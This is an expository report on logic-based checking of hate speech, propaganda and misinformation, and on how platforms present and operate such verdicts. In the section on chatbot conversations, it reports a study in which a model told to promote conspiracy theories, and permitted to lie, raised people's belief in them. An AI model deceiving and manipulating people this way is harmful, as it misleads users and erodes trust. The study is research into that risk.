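Logic is more useful for detecting propaganda and harmful rhetoric when the formulas describe a post than when they translate its content. For example, the checker can record the fact that a post compares a group to vermin, and then apply a written rule to that fact.

Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, did this with a European Union law from 2008, which requires member states to punish certain forms of incitement. The law covers intentional, public incitement to violence or hatred against a group, or a member of a group, defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. For a post p, the rule is roughly:

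Punishable(p) ↔ Public(p) ∧ Intentional(p) ∧ ∃g (Targets(p, g) ∧ Protected(g) ∧ (IncitesHatred(p, g) ∨ IncitesViolence(p, g)))

Given values for the conditions, a solver needs almost no time to apply this. The difficulty is in supplying the values, as the post about city hall shows:

- **Target group.** City employees are not a protected group, so the post is not punishable on its plain reading. If the city has recently hired many people from one ethnic minority and local readers know that "parasites" means them, the answer may change.
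- **Act.** Incitement to hatred has to go beyond rejection or contempt. Zufall and colleagues give a post that calls Muslims deceitful parasites living off German citizens as an example of incitement to hatred.
- **Intent.** German courts, whose decisions Zufall and colleagues used to interpret the law, ask whether the writer intended to create or intensify hostility. A checker can only infer this from the text.
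- **Context.** A public post on social media meets the requirement of publicity. Whether the writer was quoting somebody or joking is harder to establish.

Writing out the rule makes it easy to see how legal systems differ. The EU's minimum standard does not protect refugees as such, because the term is too general, but German law protects "sections of the population", which includes them. A checker can switch between the two by changing one premise about which groups are protected. A platform could change the same premise to fit its own policy.

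Zufall and colleagues tested the approach on about 1,000 German posts, 40 of them punishable. Two people without legal training labelled each condition, and a small language model learned to predict the labels.

| Condition | Agreement between the two annotators (kappa) | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to a group of people | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Attacks an individual as a member of a group | 0.14 | 0.00 |
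| Group defined by race, religion, nationality or ethnic origin | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Incites hatred | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Incites violence | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Punishable | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Calls for violence often use recognisable verbs, which helps both people and models. Incitement to hatred was much harder to identify, and the model had only 14 examples to learn from. Public prosecutors agreed closely with one another in a preliminary test, so legal training helps. The test used invented posts because German prosecutors must open an investigation into any real post they consider punishable.

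The F1 of 0.42 comes from predicting the conditions separately and then applying the rule. A model that predicted "punishable" directly scored 0.39 but made different errors. The direct model caught about 11 of the 40 punishable posts and wrongly flagged about 5 other posts, while the rule-based version caught about 17 and wrongly flagged about 25. With the rule-based version, however, a reviewer can see which condition the model got wrong. The direct model flagged a post attacking gay men, whom this law does not protect, but its "punishable" label doesn't show that the mistake was about the target group. The model is old and small, and a current one would probably judge the conditions better. Zufall and colleagues advise against using any such system without human supervision.

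Developers have also applied rules to the safety filters that screen chatbots' inputs and answers. *R²-Guard* (2024) links categories of unsafe content through logical rules and gives the rules weights, so that they affect a probability instead of deciding the outcome. People have to write the categories and their connections by hand. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model on 127,000 examples to reason about safety in ordinary language. Across 13 tests, its average F1 was about 6% higher than GPT-4o's with step-by-step reasoning and about 21% higher than that of LLaMA Guard 3, a filter of similar size. These tests cover many kinds of unsafe content, so they don't show how well either approach would apply a law on incitement. Reviewers also can't replay GuardReasoner's written reasoning as they could a proof.

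### Quotation, satire and coded language

Suppose someone replies to the post about city hall, "Calling council staff 'parasites' is how violence starts." The reply contains the same insult, but it is counter-speech, which opposes hateful speech. A rule that flags any post containing the insult will flag the reply too, so the rule should also require that the writer endorses the insult. Anyone writing the rule in logic has to choose explicitly whether to include that requirement, but a person or a model still has to judge whether the writer endorses the words.

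*HateCheck* (2020) tests for such cases by pairing hateful sentences with harmless ones that resemble them, so developers can see which kinds of sentence their software gets wrong. According to *Checking HateCheck* (2022), 173 of the test sentences denounce hateful statements while quoting them, 81 contain slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed, and 30 contain innocent words that look like slurs, such as "dyke" for a barrier near a beach. As with the fallacy tests, these failure rates don't show how often the software would fail on a live platform. To find that out, a platform would have to sample its own flagged posts and sort the false alarms by cause.

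Reclaimed slurs are a particular problem because the same word may be an insult from one speaker and a greeting from another. The difference is seldom clear from the text, and a platform that guessed its users' ethnicity or sexuality to work it out would create a new problem.

Satire and sarcasm can cause both missed detections and false alarms. The system built by Afroz and colleagues missed a mocking remark that a promise of citizenship was "just a lollipop and a show-off". It also flagged a passage with no propaganda in it, apparently because of the words "unlawful" and "not legally correct". Zufall and colleagues found a lot of irony in the German posts they studied and suggest giving the writer the benefit of the doubt. That protects satirists but lets people pass off sincere hatred as a joke.

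Writers can also avoid naming their targets directly. In the German posts, half of the target groups had 20 or more names, and one had 135. Some names were sarcastic, such as "gold pieces" for people of colour. Zufall and colleagues' direct model missed a football chant about building an underground line from Jerusalem to Auschwitz, which names no group and contains no violent verb. A list of coded terms helps for a while, but writers can invent new ones, and many also have innocent uses.

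### Languages and dialects

Performance in one language is a poor predictor of performance in another. Kmainasi and colleagues trained a model only on English examples and tested it on Arabic. Its F1 for deciding whether a text used any propaganda technique was 0.40, compared with 0.38 for giving the same answer every time. Its score for naming the techniques was 0.05, compared with 0.58 for a model trained on both languages.

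Piskorski and colleagues trained separate models for Bulgarian, Polish and Russian, which had F1 scores of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.07, averaged over 25 techniques. The lower Russian score is not necessarily due to the language, because the Russian model had only about a third as many training sentences, and the Russian texts were Telegram posts, while the others were parliamentary debates. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights persuasion techniques as people read. Its average F1 across techniques and nine languages is also about 0.24. Users can raise the confidence threshold to see fewer highlights, but at this accuracy many of the remaining ones may still be wrong.

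Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets labeled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. An overall accuracy figure can hide such a difference, so a platform should measure false alarms separately for each language and dialect its users write in.

### Whether propaganda is a fair category

Propaganda may be hard to detect partly because people disagree about what counts as propaganda. Da San Martino and colleagues hired professional annotators because, in early experiments, ordinary annotators were unlikely to recognise propaganda that agreed with their own beliefs. *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* (2021) says that the definition can vary with a person's social environment and upbringing. Scholars' lists of propaganda techniques range from 7 entries to at least 24,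 and Wikipedia's had 69 in 2019.

Many of the techniques are also normal in legitimate persuasion. The SemEval organisers illustrated repetition with Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" and name-calling with a headline in which the World Health Organization called the coronavirus "Public Enemy Number 1". In the debates that Piskorski and colleagues collected, about half of the sentences spoken in the Bulgarian and Polish parliaments contained at least one technique. A platform that flagged every use would put warnings on much of democratic politics. Kmainasi and colleagues caution that such systems could help to suppress criticism and satire.

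Defenders of the approach can reply that a technique is a feature of the text, whoever uses it and for whatever cause. A reader who learns that a post relies on the word "parasites" to persuade can still agree with the writer. This is a good defence of a tool that points out wording to readers who ask for it, but it is a weak defence of labelling posts "propaganda", because most people hear that word as an accusation. A builder can keep the useful part by describing the device ("this post compares people to parasites") without adding the label.

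The definition of hate speech is also disputed, and Zufall and colleagues note that research datasets use partly incompatible ones. A law at least gives platforms a definition they did not invent, and splitting it into conditions lets people see whether they disagree about the target, the act or the intent. But the EU rule covers only a small part of what people find harmful. Of 425 tweets that an earlier project had labelled abusive or insulting, fewer than 1% were punishable under it. The post about city hall would not be punishable either, so a platform could restrict it only under its own policy.

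## Presenting the verdict to readers

After analyzing the unemployment post, a checker has a formula, the official figures, a proof and a list of missing premises. These help the public only if they change what people believe or share. A publisher can choose among several kinds of message. Given that the national rate rose almost as much as the city's, each might look like this for the post.

| Kind of message | What a reader might see |
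|---|---|
| Label | "Missing context" |
| Factual correction | "The city's rate went from 2.1% to 4.3%. The national rate went from 2.0% to 4.1%." |
| Explanation of the reasoning | "Unemployment rose after the mayor took office. That doesn't show that she caused the rise." |
| Conversation | A chatbot asks why the reader blames the mayor and responds to those reasons |
| Training beforehand | A short video about people who confuse "after" with "because of" |

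Researchers have tested all five, mostly on health, climate and conspiracy claims. The messages came from people or language models, so the results show which kinds of message work but not how readers would respond to a solver's verdict.

### Explaining the faulty reasoning

Much of the case for pointing out logical errors comes from research on inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading technique and refuting an example of it before they encounter misinformation that uses it. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) describe two experiments on climate change with American adults. In one, they divided 714 people into five groups. Four groups read a mock news article that gave scientists who reject human-caused warming the same prominence as those who accept it. Beforehand, some read how the tobacco industry had staged fake debates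 of this kind, some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming, and some read both. Everyone then estimated the share of scientists who agree.

| What people read | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| Article only | 63.5% |
| Explanation of the technique, then article | 70.0% |
| The 97% figure, then article | 86.1% |
| Both, then article | 83.9% |

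The explanation undid the article's effect, but the plain fact did much more. The comparison favours the fact, because the people shown it had just read the number that the survey asked them to estimate. Neither message detectably changed support for climate policies.

The other experiment, with 392 people, used a real petition in which 31,000 people with science degrees, almost none of them climate experts, reject human-caused warming. Some participants first read an explanation of a cigarette advertisement that boasted of endorsements from 20,679 physicians. The explanation didn't mention the petition. The petition lowered the average estimate from 54.5% to 44.5%, but only to 51.6% among people who had read the explanation. These differences could be due to chance. The clearer result is that the petition moved strong supporters of free markets away from the scientific view, and the explanation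 prevented this. They had applied a lesson about cigarettes to an argument about the climate. This kind of transfer is the best reason to explain the reasoning as well as correct the facts, since a factual correction covers only one claim.

Explanations also work after people have encountered the misinformation. Two psychologists at the University of Erfurt ran six experiments in which 1,773 people heard or read a debate with a science denier. The denier might argue, for example, that nobody should have to take a vaccine that isn't 100% safe. An opponent then gave facts about the vaccine, named the trick (demanding the impossible, since no medical product is 100% safe), or did both. In the control condition, no opponent appeared. Naming the trick protected people's attitudes and intentions to act by about 0.31 standard deviations each, which puts the average person who got the rebuttal ahead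 of about 62% of those who didn't. Giving the facts protected attitudes by 0.21 and intentions by 0.33. Doing both was not clearly better than doing either alone, so a short message may be enough. The psychologists also found no sign that rebuttals backfired, even among people whose politics made them more receptive to the denier.

Whether a correction works can depend on whether it comes before or after the myth. *Testing the Effectiveness of Correction Placement and Type on Instagram* (Vraga, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested two corrections to the argument that carbon dioxide is plant food, so emitting it is good. One gave facts about the temperature and water that plants need, and the other explained that the argument oversimplifies. The explanation reduced belief in the myth whether it came before or after it, but the facts worked only when they came after. John Cook, who worked on both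 this study and the 2017 one, writes on his website Cranky Uncle that a myth seen last cancelled any benefit the facts might have had. Readers still found the factual correction more credible than the explanation. *Testing Logic-based and Humor-based Corrections for Science, Health, and Political Misinformation* (Vraga, Kim and Cook, 2019) covered climate change, gun control and HPV vaccination, and its results varied by topic.

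Explaining the reasoning therefore seems to work about as well as correcting the facts, with modest effects and some advantage when the misinformation comes later. But the explanations in these experiments were correct. The calculations with realistic rates showed that a fallacy detector on a platform would often attach explanations of fallacies to good arguments, and the experiments did not test how such mistaken explanations affect readers.

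### Labels and written verdicts

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested fact-checks closer to an automated checker's ordinary output. In a randomised experiment, people judged political headlines, some with a language model's fact-check attached. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones or to choose accurate ones to share. Human fact-checks improved both.

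People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when the model was unsure about them. The second effect is a problem for a logic-based checker, because "undetermined" is often the only accurate result a solver can return. Readers may take it as mild support for the claim, so the message should state what evidence is missing, or the publisher should wait for a definite answer.

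The fact-checks made people more willing to share true headlines that the model had labelled correctly, which is a reason to publish confirmations as well as refutations. Some participants could choose whether to see the fact-checks. Those who looked were more willing to share both true and false headlines, and more likely to believe the false ones but not the true ones. They may have differed from the others from the start, so this doesn't prove that looking caused the difference. The model is also several years old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes.

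A more detailed explanation won't necessarily make readers more receptive to a correction. In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) compared styles of correcting false posts, including hedged versus direct wording and more versus less detailed explanations, and found that style made very little difference.

### Conversations with a chatbot

Conversations have produced some of the largest changes in belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo received each description and instructions to change the person's mind, then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

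On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Nearly three quarters therefore did not end below the midpoint, but the average drop showed no sign of fading after two months.

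*Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the manuscript and the published analysis applied the participant screening criteria inconsistently. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers found the inconsistencies themselves and say the findings held up in a reanalysis. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 748 people in one experiment and 1,346 in the other, and the accompanying summary still gives a reduction of about 20%. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the original analysis.

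Later studies support the main finding, though several of the same researchers worked on them. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. A conversation reduced their confidence in the claims more than a statement that the claims were wrong, which is roughly what a label provides. People with the strongest beliefs changed the most. Arguments tailored to a person's values did no better than those tailored to the person's information.

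*Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. Other work suggests that the models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of relevant evidence. A believer may have a dozen specific points, and a published fact-check covers only those its writer expected.

The same skill can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a model that argued either for or against it and whose instructions allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower belief. Arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective, although it produced more of the very large changes. Correcting the false claims afterwards reversed the increases in belief. Telling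 the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

This suggests using a logic-based checker inside the conversation. The chatbot would draft a reply, the checker would test each factual statement in it, and the chatbot would drop any statement the accepted facts did not support. That would block invented evidence but not a one-sided selection of true statements. These experiments did not include such a system, and a slow checker would spoil the conversation.

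### Training people in advance

Training aims to help people notice bad reasoning when no checker is available. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes short videos about five techniques: emotional manipulation, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warns viewers, refutes the technique and shows a harmless example, such as a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The examples are fictitious and non-political so that viewers don't feel their side is under attack.

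*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports a test of this approach on a real platform. The researchers showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation as an advertisement to 375,597 British Instagram users aged 18 to 34, then ran a poll about an invented fearmongering headline. Viewers were 21 percentage points more accurate than a control group at spotting the manipulation, and the effect was still there five months later. But a user who now thought every headline was manipulative would also have answered correctly, so a poll about one manipulative headline doesn't show whether people became better judges or just more suspicious.

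*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (2026) says that inoculation has been found fairly stable over time, but cites recent studies that raise doubts about how well warnings protect people.

Chatbots can also teach people about fallacies through debate. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFTutor, which debates a passage with someone who thinks the passage is well reasoned. In each round, LFTutor looks for what the person's argument lacks and chooses whether to explain a flaw, ask for evidence, question the assumption that links the evidence to the claim, or refute the argument. A second model call then checks that the reply follows the chosen approach.

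Another model judged that LFTutor held its position in 87.9% of 1,000 debates with simulated students, while GPT-4o with a simple tutoring prompt did so in 8.7%. Twenty human volunteers tried both and rated LFTutor more helpful, at 4.15 out of 5 compared with 3.35. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the volunteers became better at spotting fallacies, so the study does not show that the tutor taught them anything.

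Holding firm also has a drawback, because a tutor that rarely gives way will sometimes defend a wrong label against a student who is right. People who label fallacies carefully often disagree, and the volunteers debated two passages that participants had judged logically valid.

Emotional wording makes fallacies harder to spot. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, took 200 fallacious arguments from quiz websites and had language models write 800 emotional versions. The models added a story or a vivid image, or used loaded words, for example changing "People who don't like K-pop are racist" to "People who hate K-pop are racist". Three people judged each argument.

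The judges saw some fallacy in about 91% of the original arguments and 86% of the emotional ones. Their F1 for naming the type of fallacy fell from 0.563 to about 0.48, a drop of 14.5%. Emotional wording made the arguments more convincing by only 0.04 standard deviations. Judges who reported feeling fear had an F1 of 0.28, compared with 0.44 for those who felt no emotion and 0.53 for those who felt enjoyment. The judges reported these feelings themselves, so the feelings may not have caused the differences. Every original argument was fallacious, so the experiment doesn't show whether emotional wording also makes people suspect good arguments.

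The finding suggests that the loss of loaded language when a checker translates text into logic may be useful, because readers who see the stripped version next to the original may find the reasoning easier to judge. For example, "The parasites in city hall are killing this town, so vote them out" becomes "City staff are harming the town, so vote for someone else", and the reader can ask what the harm is. A publisher could test this cheaply by showing the two versions to different groups.

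### Putting a proof into plain language

Most readers can't use a formal proof. The proof for the unemployment post takes only a line or two to compare 4.3 with twice 2.1, but a reader still has to know that u(m, t) stands for the unadjusted rate in one city. A proof with dozens of premises would mean nothing to most people. A formal proof also doesn't show whether the figures are right or whether the formula matches the post, which are the things readers are most likely to wonder about. Kekatos and colleagues write that a guarantee "no non-expert can interpret has no democratic value" and list how readers interpret such guarantees as an open problem.

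Proofs may still help readers who never read them, because a journalist or a rival fact-checker can rerun a proof and complain publicly if it fails. This only works if somebody actually reruns the proofs.

Everyone else needs a plain-language version. A language model will usually write it, and the model can introduce errors even when the solver has made none. The table gives invented examples.

| Solver's result | Tempting wording | What a reader may conclude | Safer wording |
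|---|---|---|---|
| The unadjusted figures prove the claim | "True: unemployment has doubled" | The mayor is to blame | "The unadjusted rate doubled here. It also doubled nationally." |
| Undetermined | "There is no evidence for this" | The claim is false | "The city has not yet published the figure that would settle this." |
| The inference is invalid | "This argument is invalid" | Its conclusion is false | "The rise alone doesn't show that her policies caused it, though they may have." |
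| The premises conflict | "Experts disagree" | Nobody can know | "Two sources give different figures for the same month." |

The words "valid" and "sound" mislead readers. In everyday English a "valid point" is a good one, so "the argument is valid" will read as an endorsement, even when the premises are false. It is safer to leave both words out of anything the public reads.

The model may also add a reason that played no part in the proof, such as "because of the national recession". Kekatos and colleagues propose a formal test of whether the evidence that the checker used entails the published explanation. They know of no system that does this across different kinds of fact-checker, though it is feasible for restricted kinds of claim. A builder could approximate the test by translating the explanation back into logic and using the solver to check whether the premises prove it. That would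 catch the invented recession, but not a true sentence that misleads.

For simple claims, a fixed template is safer than free prose because it leaves a language model no room to invent anything. One such template is "The [measure] in [place] went from [number] to [number] between [date] and [date], according to [source]." The result is stiff, but it shows readers the scope and the source, which are the parts most worth disputing.

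### Distrust and over-reliance

Some readers reject a verdict because of who delivers it, but the messenger may matter less than people expect. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, the conversations had larger effects on people who trusted AI and institutions more. They also reduced belief among people with minimal trust in AI, by an estimated 6.7 to 13.6 points. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* tested the arguments on 955 people, and ScienceUpFirst reports that they worked as well when they seemed to come from a human.

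In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible they found its answers depended mainly on their own characteristics. Ratings were higher among younger people and those who already accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change or knew ChatGPT well. A checker may therefore be most credible to readers who already accept the facts and need it least.

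Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination against misinformation*, found that the reliability of a correction's source made a difference only for people with training, who relied less on the misinformation when a highly credible source corrected it.

Readers can also trust a system too much, and a convincing explanation can make this worse. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against them, and reported more trust in AI afterwards. A publisher that chose its chatbot by user satisfaction could end up with the misleading one.

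Readers who become more sceptical of a checker's verdicts can end up wrong more often. Suppose a checker is right about 900 claims out of 1,000. Readers who accept every verdict will be wrong about 100 claims. If an explanation helps them catch 40 of those mistakes but also leads them to reject 90 correct verdicts, they will be wrong about 150 claims (60 + 90). A fair test of explanations has to count both the wrong verdicts readers accept and the correct ones they reject.

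### Changing beliefs and changing behaviour

People can accept a correction and carry on much as before. Researchers call one form of this the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on information after it has been retracted. Buczel and colleagues found that people's belief in the misinformation predicted this reliance, while their belief in the retraction did not. Readers may know that a claim was corrected and still believe it, so a survey should ask about both.

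Conversations with AI can also change attitudes towards people, which matters for harmful rhetoric. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the conversations to theories about Jews. The Anti-Defamation League, a campaign group against antisemitism that supported the work, says on its website that they durably reduced belief in the theories and made participants' views of Jews more favourable (ADL). That gives some reason to answer the factual claims behind abusive posts, even though a solver can't assess the abuse.

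Evidence about behaviour is more limited. The 2024 conversations changed people's stated intentions, but the corrected analysis of intentions to protest uses only one part of the second experiment. Cook and colleagues found that people's estimates of scientific agreement changed far more than their support for climate policies. DeVerna and colleagues asked people what they would share rather than recording what they did share.

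The closest look at sharing comes from the 2026 experiments with the persuasive chatbot, in which participants wrote mock social media posts. Conversations against conspiracy theories had a large positive effect on the posts, while conversations for them had little effect, even though both had changed people's beliefs. People may be more reluctant to repeat a conspiracy theory in public than to believe it privately. If so, a survey of beliefs would miss part of a correction's benefit. However, people writing mock posts for researchers don't get the rewards of posting to friends who already agree.

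To learn whether verdicts change sharing, a platform would have to show them to a random half of the people who see a post and compare the number of reshares in each half. The Instagram advertisement reached more than 375,000 people in a controlled trial, so a large trial is feasible. The trial should also include verdicts on true posts, because a checker that reduces the sharing of true and false posts equally has not made people more selective about what they share.

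## Running the checker on a public platform

A platform that runs a logic-based checker has to decide who supplies its premises, what happens to a post when the solver refutes it, who hears the author's complaint, and how to correct wrong verdicts. Large platforms used to hand much of this work to professional fact-checkers, but they have done so less since January 2025, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

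### Fact-checking at the end of 2026

Meta's programme paid independent organisations to rate posts, and many came to depend on it. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) listed nearly 160 participating projects in early 2025, about a third of the world's active fact-checkers. The programme continues in other countries, but the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, found that Meta's share of the average fact-checker's revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025. About 76% of those surveyed described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, 20.4% faced lawsuits in 2025, and nearly 30% faced pressure or interference from governments.

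Most fact-checking projects have survived. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. PolitiFact replaced the money it lost from Meta and took in nearly $3 million in 2025, according to INMA's *Everyone Needs a Fact-Checker*. Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, said at GlobalFact, the profession's annual conference, in June 2026 that critics had accused fact-checkers of bias "even when we made every effort to be fair". *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) also reports complaints at the conference that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business.

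In the US, Meta replaced professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system that began on X. Users write short notes with sources, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. In September 2026 Meta started testing the system in 16 Latin American countries. The board Meta set up to review its moderation urged it to keep fact-checkers alongside Community Notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

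Notes and fact-checks tend to cover different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. He found that 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did under the old US programme, and that its system needs time to become established.

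AI now writes many of the Community Notes that readers see on X. X admitted the first AI note writers in September 2025. Their share of the notes that raters found helpful was about 11% in December and 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes by May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a single AI writer, built by X's Community Notes team, that produced 52% of the displayed notes in June. It drafts notes with versions of Grok, X's chatbot, and human ratings still decide which notes appear.

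People with different politics seem to accept notes written by AI, though not equally. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. These ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was accurate.

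Many users skip the notes and ask a chatbot whether a post is true. *The collapse of trust in facts* (Watt and Riedlinger, 2026) cites a study of more than 130,000 posts about the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran. The study found that Grok often failed to tell real footage from AI-generated footage, and once called a fabricated video of a damaged airport genuine. Current models may do better, but a chatbot's reply still doesn't include a record of the check that someone else could rerun.

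### Who chooses the premises

Whoever chooses the premises has more influence over the verdicts than whoever runs the solver. The claim in the unemployment post is true under the unadjusted figures and false under the seasonally adjusted ones. A platform could leave such choices to its own staff, a government, professional fact-checkers or its users, and there are reasons to distrust each.

A platform's owners have commercial and political interests, and Meta showed how quickly they can change policy. A government would choose the standards for judging its critics. Fact-checkers are more independent, but 56.9% of the organisations in the IFCN survey got at least half their revenue from one source, so a platform that pays them could pressure them. Users could vote on premises as they vote on Community Notes. But Mündges (2026) argues in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing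 What Success Looks Like* that requiring agreement across political camps lets partisans block accurate notes they dislike. Mündges coordinates a European fact-checking network, so he has a stake in the comparison.

Settling definitions before anyone knows whom they will help could reduce the problem. A panel of people who usually disagree could decide in advance that "unemployment", without further detail, means the seasonally adjusted rate, and that the checker will also test and report other common readings. The same rule would apply to the mayor and her opponents. The panel couldn't anticipate every topic, and some members would guess which definition favours their side, but they would be arguing about a general rule instead of a particular politician.

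Facts about new events need a faster process, and X offers a possible model. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how, since February 2026, Grok has drafted some Community Notes that contributors then refine through ratings and suggestions. A checker could similarly publish its plain-English reading of a claim and the premises it plans to use, then let people propose changes before it issues a verdict. Each premise should include its source, its date and the name of the person or body that approved it.

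Letting a language model choose would not make the choice neutral. Hibrid.info, a fact-checking group in Kosovo, asked ChatGPT, the Chinese model DeepSeek and the Russian assistant Alice the same questions and presented the results at GlobalFact. Alice refused more questions and was less accurate on sensitive topics. A user's location could also affect the answers.

### What a verdict triggers

The mildest option is to publish nothing and pass the result to a human fact-checker as a lead. A wrong verdict then wastes a few minutes of the fact-checker's time. This option suits results that depend on an unstated premise or a doubtful translation.

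A note adds information but leaves the post in place, so readers can ignore a bad one. A good note may still limit the damage from a misleading post. Miller and colleagues cite two studies of X. One measured a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared, and the other estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Neither study involved a solver's verdicts. Notes often arrive after a post has already had most of its views.

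Reducing a post's reach is harsher than it looks, because the author may not notice and so may never complain. A "false" rating under Meta's old fact-checking programme reduced a post's reach, while a Community Note does not. An operator could reduce reach only for fast-spreading claims that a person has confirmed as refuted.

A solver's refutation is a poor reason to remove content, since most false statements are legal and the formula may be wrong. Removal also prevents readers from seeing the evidence and judging for themselves. Authorities that block content often rely on other grounds. Lithuania's broadcasting regulator, for example, has blocked more than 1,000 internet domains for violating EU sanctions against Russia. A platform may have to remove threats or incitement, but those decisions depend on legal conditions like those discussed earlier, not on whether a claim is true.

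The operator also has to decide whether a verdict on one post applies to copies of it. Meta's software attaches fact-checkers' ratings to matching posts, but people have to write and approve a separate Community Note for each copy. This probably explains most of the gap Mündges points out between the 49.34 million items labelled in the EU in 2025 and the roughly 50,000 notes published in the US over a year and a half.

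Matching also spreads mistakes, since a wrong verdict on a claim with 10,000 copies produces 10,000 wrong labels. A program may also match a post that quotes the claim in order to rebut it. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted test for whether two claims are the same. A logic-based checker could provide a partial test by using its solver to check whether the two claims' formulas are equivalent, which would distinguish "doubled" from "tripled". Somebody would still have to check whether the author of the matched post endorses the claim.

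### One day's volume

Suppose a platform checks a million posts a day and 20,000 of them contain a false claim. The checker catches 80% of these. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other posts (its false-positive rate). A reviewer needs five minutes per flag and reviews for six hours a day. The table compares checking all the posts with checking only the 10,000 that users most often ask about, assuming 20% of those contain a false claim.

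| | Every post | Most-requested posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts with a false claim | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,800 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 95% |
| Reviewers needed to check every flag | about 360 | about 23 |

If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of accurate posts, checking everything would produce about 3.6 million wrong flags a year, or about 10,000 a day. That rate is optimistic. VeriFin rejected about 6% of GPT-5.5's correct answers even though it was working with tidy company accounts, and at that rate the platform would wrongly flag about 61,000 posts a day.

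Checking only requested posts misses most of the false ones, but it concentrates on those that people have seen and doubted. Organised groups can exploit this by requesting checks on their opponents' posts. The requested posts may also be harder to judge, which would raise the false-positive rate. X chooses posts for its AI writers partly based on such requests, and weights each request by how useful the same person's earlier requests were.

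X also limits how many notes each AI writer can submit a day, based on its record. A writer's score is the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the number with enough ratings to count. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. A platform could limit a logic-based checker in the same way, using the share of its verdicts that reviewers overturn. The checker would then have to build a good record on each topic, perhaps starting with official statistics, before it could publish more on that topic.

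### Appeals

Appeals catch only a small part of the errors. Suppose that, when the platform checks everything, 5% of the wrongly flagged authors and 1% of the rightly flagged ones appeal. Reviewers would receive 650 appeals a day and might correct 490 mistakes, but the other 9,310 wrong flags would stand. The platform therefore also needs to review a random sample of the flags that nobody contests.

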